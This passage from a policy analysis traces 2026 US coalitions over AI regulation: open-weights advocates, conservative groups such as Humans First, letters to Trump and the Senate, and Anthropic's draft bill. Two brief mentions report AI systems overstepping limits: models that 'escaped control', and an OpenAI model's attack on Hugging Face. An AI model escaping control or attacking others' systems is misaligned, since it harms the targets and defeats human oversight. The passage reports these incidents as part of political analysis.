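But no civil liberties group signed the July letter, though its signatories extend beyond companies to Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the research group EleutherAI. One possible reason is that the letter defends open models on grounds of competition, cybersecurity and American leadership, without mentioning free speech or other rights. The 1990s encryption alliance had combined arguments about rights with arguments about trade. Palantir's signature may also have deterred privacy groups, because the company sells data-analysis systems to the military and immigration authorities.

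Nvidia's references to the Clipper chip do not seem to have revived the old alliance either. Legis1 lists mainly companies and trade associations as lobbying on the Chip Security Act. Privacy groups have less reason to object to tracking a processor in a data centre than to tracking a person, and the bill would not stop anyone from publishing software.

Open-source advocates and civil libertarians could disagree more seriously over surveillance. The ACLU valued Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon because it set limits on the government's use of Claude that the law did not. An agency that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers has no supplier who can refuse a contract over surveillance. Open-source advocates see that independence as the purpose of open weights, but civil libertarians can accept it only if Congress passes the limits that Anthropic tried to set by contract.

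## Safety groups, conservatives and the bills in Congress

AI safety groups took little part in the open-weights campaign or in Anthropic's lawsuits. To get binding rules they had to persuade a Republican Congress and president, so they needed allies whom Republicans would listen to. By the autumn of 2026 they had found some among family organisations, pastors and populists loyal to Trump. These allies used national security arguments when they wrote to the president, but many had already fallen out with the AI industry over children, jobs, religion and states' right to make their own laws.

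### The revolt over state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she had not known the ban was in it. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, describes opposition that stretched from Bernie Sanders and union leaders to religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who hosts the *War Room* podcast. (MAGA, for "Make America Great Again", is Trump's movement.)

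The conservatives had different reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared for a child-protection law her legislature had just passed, and said it was important that "we don't beta-test on our kids". Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that urges caution, thought the main objection on the right was the religious belief that God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who has worked on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to create something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Other opponents feared unemployment. Woolf does not list national security among the reasons.

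Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, negotiated a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years, but it collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators already knew the ban would fail when they voted.

In a letter, 17 Republican governors endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but rejected the ban because it would take away states' powers to protect their citizens. Abiri argues that talk of a race with China turns AI regulation into a test of patriotism. These governors accepted the race and still opposed the ban that supporters of the race wanted, apparently without much political damage.

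### Family groups and security hawks

The Alliance for a Better Future, which launched in March 2026, gave some of these conservatives a permanent organisation. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* lists the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Institute for Family Studies, the Heritage Foundation and the American Principles Project among the alliance's members. The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and on advertisements featuring parents, creators and workers, which could be as little as a tenth of what the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, had to spend.

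Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" while removing state protections. The launch video ended with the question of whether people would control AI or AI would control them. An AI safety group could have used the same line, but the video blamed the danger on rich companies. Axios reports nothing in the launch about China or weapons.

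Some of the same conservatives do make security arguments about chips. In August 2026 the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm, Heritage Action, joined American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation in asking House leaders to keep three chip-control bills in the annual defence bill. They warned that letting adversaries buy the chips and tools to challenge American dominance was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). That argument put them on the same side as AI safety groups and against the White House.

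Security explains this alliance well, since it is almost the only reason the three groups gave. It explains much less about why some conservatives want rules for chatbots or want to keep state laws. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* (2025) combines the two concerns. It calls for America to lead the world in AI "for human flourishing", a goal that a conservative could hold while favouring either more rules or fewer.

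AI safety groups have courted Republicans whose main concerns differ from their own. Built In reported that Public First Action, which Anthropic supports, planned television advertisements thanking Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. The group had reason to thank her for her vote on the state-law ban.

### How Humans First began

Humans First, the best-known of the new conservative groups, began as a project of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that in the summer of 2025 Joe Allen began discussing a popular movement with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of CAIS. Allen did not share their belief that AI might end in collective ruin, but he thought their warnings could move people. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First, and CAIS gave it a loan.

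Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with a left wing and a right wing. Steinhauser had recommended Amy Kremer to lead the right wing. She had organised some of the first Tea Party protests and several pro-Trump groups. She had also helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack.

The experiment lasted about a month. In April the group rebranded itself as a movement of grassroots conservatives for "an America First AI policy", with Kremer as its chair, and the progressives left to form their own organisation. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that the left and the right had completely different vocabularies and ways of working. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, also left.

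Kremer said she had joined because of stories about children manipulated by chatbots, and about adults whom AI had helped commit crimes or take their own lives. In an April article, Kremer (2026) wrote mostly about money, accusing "Big AI billionaires" of trying to buy the conservative movement and praising Blackburn and Josh Hawley for standing up to them. She does not seem to have joined out of concern about foreign enemies or dangerous models.

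### The letter asking Trump for mandatory testing

A month later Humans First wrote to Trump in very different terms. More than 60 of his supporters signed the letter, including Bannon, Kremer and about three dozen church leaders. They asked for an executive order requiring the government to test and approve the most powerful AI models before release, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

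Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes the letter's list of dangers, which covers cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, election integrity, biosecurity and the armed forces. The signatories compared the most capable models with nuclear material and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. The letter also mentioned children, workers and the American "way of life", but its case for testing rested mainly on treating dangerous capabilities as a national security threat.

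Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that even the officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval of models. Jacobson and colleagues' study of state laws suggests that licensing drives Republicans away, but the Republicans behind the letter asked for it from the start. The letter is only weak evidence against that pattern, however, because they were activists and pastors, who do not have to defend a vote to business donors.

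The timing suggests why they chose security. Anthropic's Mythos had appeared the month before, and officials were discussing a review of new models. Four days before Humans First sent its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a bipartisan AI safety lobbying group, also wrote to Trump. ARI (2026) said that Mythos showed the "broad national security risks" of advanced models and asked for something stronger than voluntary oversight by developers. Its argument was much the same as the pastors'.

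The letter's signers did not get what they asked for. On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an order that contained only voluntary controls, and people blamed his allies in Silicon Valley, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. The order he signed on 2 June was also voluntary. The signers may have made it easier for officials to revive the order, but the banks' fear of cyberattacks had also led the Treasury to get involved, so the letter was at most one influence among several.

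In the autumn, Humans First shifted its focus from dangerous models to foreigners. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reported on 16 October that the group had issued an "America First AI Policy" platform. Export controls are an easy choice for a conservative group because, among the measures in the AI Policy Institute's poll, they are the one for which Republican voters' support most clearly exceeded Democrats'. The reason for visa restrictions is less obvious, since they can be a security measure, because a foreign employee might steal model weights, or a jobs measure, because foreign engineers compete with American ones. Woolf describes a right that was already angry about visas for skilled workers and remained so after the administration raised the fee to $100,000. Humans First may therefore be offering a security reason for restrictions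 its supporters already wanted.

### The letter of 16 September

The widest alliance for binding rules formed around a letter to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The text published by ARI (2026) lists 20 organisations as signatories, including the progressive lobbying group Demand Progress Action and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. It also lists five individuals, among them Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

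They made three demands:

- The government, and not AI companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent auditors should evaluate the models and their development, before companies use them internally as well as before they release them.
- Federal law should set a minimum standard and leave the states free to go further.

The signers based these demands mainly on the summer's incidents and on whistleblower accounts, which in their view showed "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They complained that companies had released harmful products and had not been open about models that escaped control. They mention "national security" once, beside "the future of American communities", and do not mention China. Their argument is about loss of control and broken trust, with security as an extra reason.

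A week before the Senate letter, 28 organisations, including Public Citizen and Fight for the Future, asked Trump to publish his review framework. At the end of their letter, which ARI (2026) also published, they wrote that more public debate would help the government "maintain its lead over China in the AI race". Eight organisations signed both letters, although the Senate letter does not mention the race. Progressive signers' objections to language about beating Beijing may therefore not be why the Senate letter contains so little about security.

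This is close to the comparison that agency comments could not provide, of the same groups writing to different readers in the same month. The two letters had different subjects and mostly different signers, which could also explain the difference in language. But a third letter, which some AI leaders sent to Trump on 30 July about the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face and ARI (2026) published, fits the pattern. It listed risks to "our private sector, our national security, and the American public". Safety groups seem to use security language when they address this administration and drop it when they write to people who might respond to something else.

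The Institute for Family Studies probably cared most about the third demand, since it had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws long before the letter. State power was also at issue in the revolt of 2025 and in the Alliance for a Better Future's complaint about lost protections. The issue gives a social conservative a reason to sign beside a progressive who wants tougher rules in California, even if neither believes that AI might destroy humanity.

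### Who signed which letter

The table covers the four main letters of 2026 and the signatories that best distinguish the camps. Individuals signed the Humans First letter, and press reports name only some of them, so the last column lists the known links.

| Signatory | Kind of group | Open weights (July) | Framework release (9 September) | Senate safety standards (16 September) | Humans First (May) |
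|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | | More than 270 companies and organisations | 28 organisations | 20 organisations, 5 individuals | More than 60 individuals |
| Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google | Industry | Signed | | | |
| Hugging Face, Mozilla, Linux Foundation | Open-source advocates | Signed | | | |
| Center for Democracy and Technology, Fight for the Future, Restore The Fourth – Action | Civil libertarians | | Signed | | |
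| Americans for Prosperity, R Street Institute | Free-market right | | Signed | | |
| Common Cause, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge | Consumer and good-government groups | | Signed | Signed | |
| Design It For Us, Tech Oversight Project | Critics of large technology firms | | Signed | Signed | |
| Demand Progress | Progressives | Signed by neither arm | Signed | Signed through its lobbying arm | |
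| ARI | AI safety | | Signed | Signed | |
| Alliance for Secure AI | AI safety | | Signed | Signed | Its head, Steinhauser |
| Future of Life Institute | AI safety | | | Signed | Jason Van Beek |
| Institute for Family Studies | Social conservatives | | | Signed | Michael Toscano |
| CAIS Action Fund | AI safety | | | Signed | |
| Anthropic, EFF, ACLU | Industry; civil libertarians | | | | |

None of the signatories on Microsoft's open-weights list signed either September letter, even though the organisations that asked for the framework's release argued that secrecy put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. Companies may have stayed off the letters to avoid annoying the officials who were about to review their models.

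Eight organisations signed both September letters, making up 40 per cent of the Senate letter's signatories. Two of them, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI, are safety groups. The other six are consumer, good-government or progressive organisations and critics of large technology firms. They belong to none of the four camps that usually feature in arguments about AI and security, and they were campaigning against corporate power long before AI models and bioweapons became a concern.

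Different conservative groups signed the two September letters. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets, signed the letter about secrecy. They wanted to see the government's rules but did not ask for new ones. The Institute for Family Studies signed only the other letter, which asked for binding rules. Describing both letters as the work of a left-right coalition would be accurate but would hide this split on the right.

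The civil libertarians divided along the same line. The Center for Democracy and Technology led the framework letter with ARI, but neither it nor the other privacy groups on that letter signed the Senate letter a week later. EFF and the ACLU signed neither letter. Publishing the rules suits every civil libertarian, but since the 1990s EFF has resisted government power to set standards for software.

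The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* shows that at least three organisations connect the Senate letter with Humans First, through staff who signed the earlier letter. Only the Alliance for Secure AI connects all three letters. Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser, also recruited Kremer, so a good deal of the link between Washington's safety lobby and Trump's grassroots supporters depends on him.

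### Anthropic's draft and the argument over pacing

The Senate letter set out its signers' minimum demands. A month later, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

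The third point conflicts with the conservatives' reason for joining. A safety group might think it worth accepting weaker state powers to get strong federal standards, but the Institute for Family Studies would be giving up the state powers it had fought for.

The camps have principled reasons to disagree about the court requirement. Humans First wants developers to wait for government approval, which would keep a model off the market until officials approved it. Anthropic's draft would let a model go on sale unless officials proved an imminent catastrophe in court. That is hard to prove about a model nobody has used yet, so safety groups have a fair reason to dislike the clause. A civil libertarian could consider it the draft's best feature, because it provides the judicial review that the encryption licences of the 1990s and the June letter to Anthropic lacked.

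In November Dario Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Laboratories would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. The proposal mainly addresses AI systems speeding up their own development, which is a worry about control, so it has more in common with the Senate letter than with the Humans First letter.

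David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), as he had called the laboratories' July warnings about open weights. The charge has some merit, because large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than new rivals. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's companies had all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and it is reasonable to ask who bears the cost of a restriction that a market's leading firms all want.

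The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture. It would bind whichever company had just built a much stronger model, and a competitor a few months behind could use the time to catch up. A company trying to protect its lead would more likely ask for a fixed entry requirement that didn't restrict its own research. The October draft fits Sacks's charge better than the November plan, since a weak rule that a big laboratory can easily satisfy, and that also cancels stricter state laws, is roughly what a captured regulator would write. Safety advocates and Sacks criticised Anthropic from opposite directions, but both could have been right about the draft.

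Neither side's argument depends much on national security. Sacks could add that a waiting period would help China, which is the simplest form of the competition argument. Amodei's answer would have to include tighter chip controls, which he already supports.

### What the new allies cost

The first criticism of safety groups' alliance with conservatives came from the right. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a long attack on Humans First in the conservative newsletter *The Dossier*, calls the group a censorship vehicle built by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much AI safety work. The newsletter's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, argued that the group was presenting a left-wing agenda as conservative. He also claimed that this agenda would lose the race with China, using the competition version of the national security argument against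 fellow conservatives.

The accusation is partly fair. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024, according to Transformer, which discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz. She told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid its loan from CAIS, but declined to say how much it was. The loan does not show that the supporters are insincere, however. Bannon had been warning about AI for more than a year, Allen had his own religious objections, and even The Dossier concedes that Bannon's scepticism might be genuine.

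The alliance with the left also suffered. According to The Dossier, Bannon had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, and the Progressive Democrats of America. The declaration's website emphasises human control, children's safety and corporate accountability, and says that voters in both parties want all of them. The two sides found it harder to run an organisation together than to agree on principles. After Humans First split, the head of its left wing helped to set up a separate group and then left, while the conservative half hired advisers and began to campaign.

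Humans First also began opposing data centres, which brought it together with progressives again. Before a protest in New Jersey in July, some self-described progressives who had planned to attend wrote to the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, because they worried that the national group stood for white nationalism and immigration raids. More than 30 people of all political persuasions came anyway, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. A local protest can apparently go ahead despite an awkward partner, perhaps because most of those present haven't looked the partner up, as lawyers at a national civil liberties group would.

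The visa restrictions in the Humans First platform give civil liberties groups a concrete reason to stay away. The ACLU has long defended immigrants, and a rule that restricts researchers by nationality resembles the June letter to Anthropic, which shut out the company's own foreign staff. The platform cannot be why the ACLU and EFF did not sign the Senate letter, because it came out a month later. Humans First did not sign that letter either, but its allies did, so Demand Progress Action could appear beside the Institute for Family Studies without appearing beside Bannon. If Humans First signs the next letter, some progressive groups will probably decline to sign because of the visa proposal.

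It should also trouble the safety groups themselves. In a 2025 policy statement, CAIS supported tighter enforcement of chip export controls, as Humans First now does, but also immigration reform to make it easier for foreign researchers to stay and so retain "the best and brightest workforce". Humans First, which CAIS helped create, wants to restrict those researchers' visas. CAIS has long made security arguments, and another of its 2025 documents groups its proposals under its three headings of nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. CAIS treated foreign talent as part of competitiveness, while Humans First appears to treat foreigners as part of the threat.

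One possible compromise is for laboratories to keep recruiting from abroad but vet staff according to the risk each person poses, as Khawam and Schnabel (2026) propose in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Safety groups could support this, and a security official might prefer it, since an American employee can also sell secrets. A Humans First supporter who mainly wants fewer foreign engineers would gain nothing from it, so the response to the proposal would show fairly quickly whether security or jobs motivated the visa plank.

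Meanwhile the administration has begun to use security language against AI's opponents. Klippenstein (2026) reports in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* that in September Trump described the opposition as a treasonous conspiracy traced back to China. The same month, the Justice Department warned that people could be criminally liable for public activity that would "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power". The warning did not mention protests, and Klippenstein infers the link to data centres from the timing. If prosecutors acted on it, they might charge a progressive in New Jersey or a passenger on Kremer's anti-data-centre bus. Civil libertarians who reject Kremer's visa policy would then have a strong reason to defend her in court.
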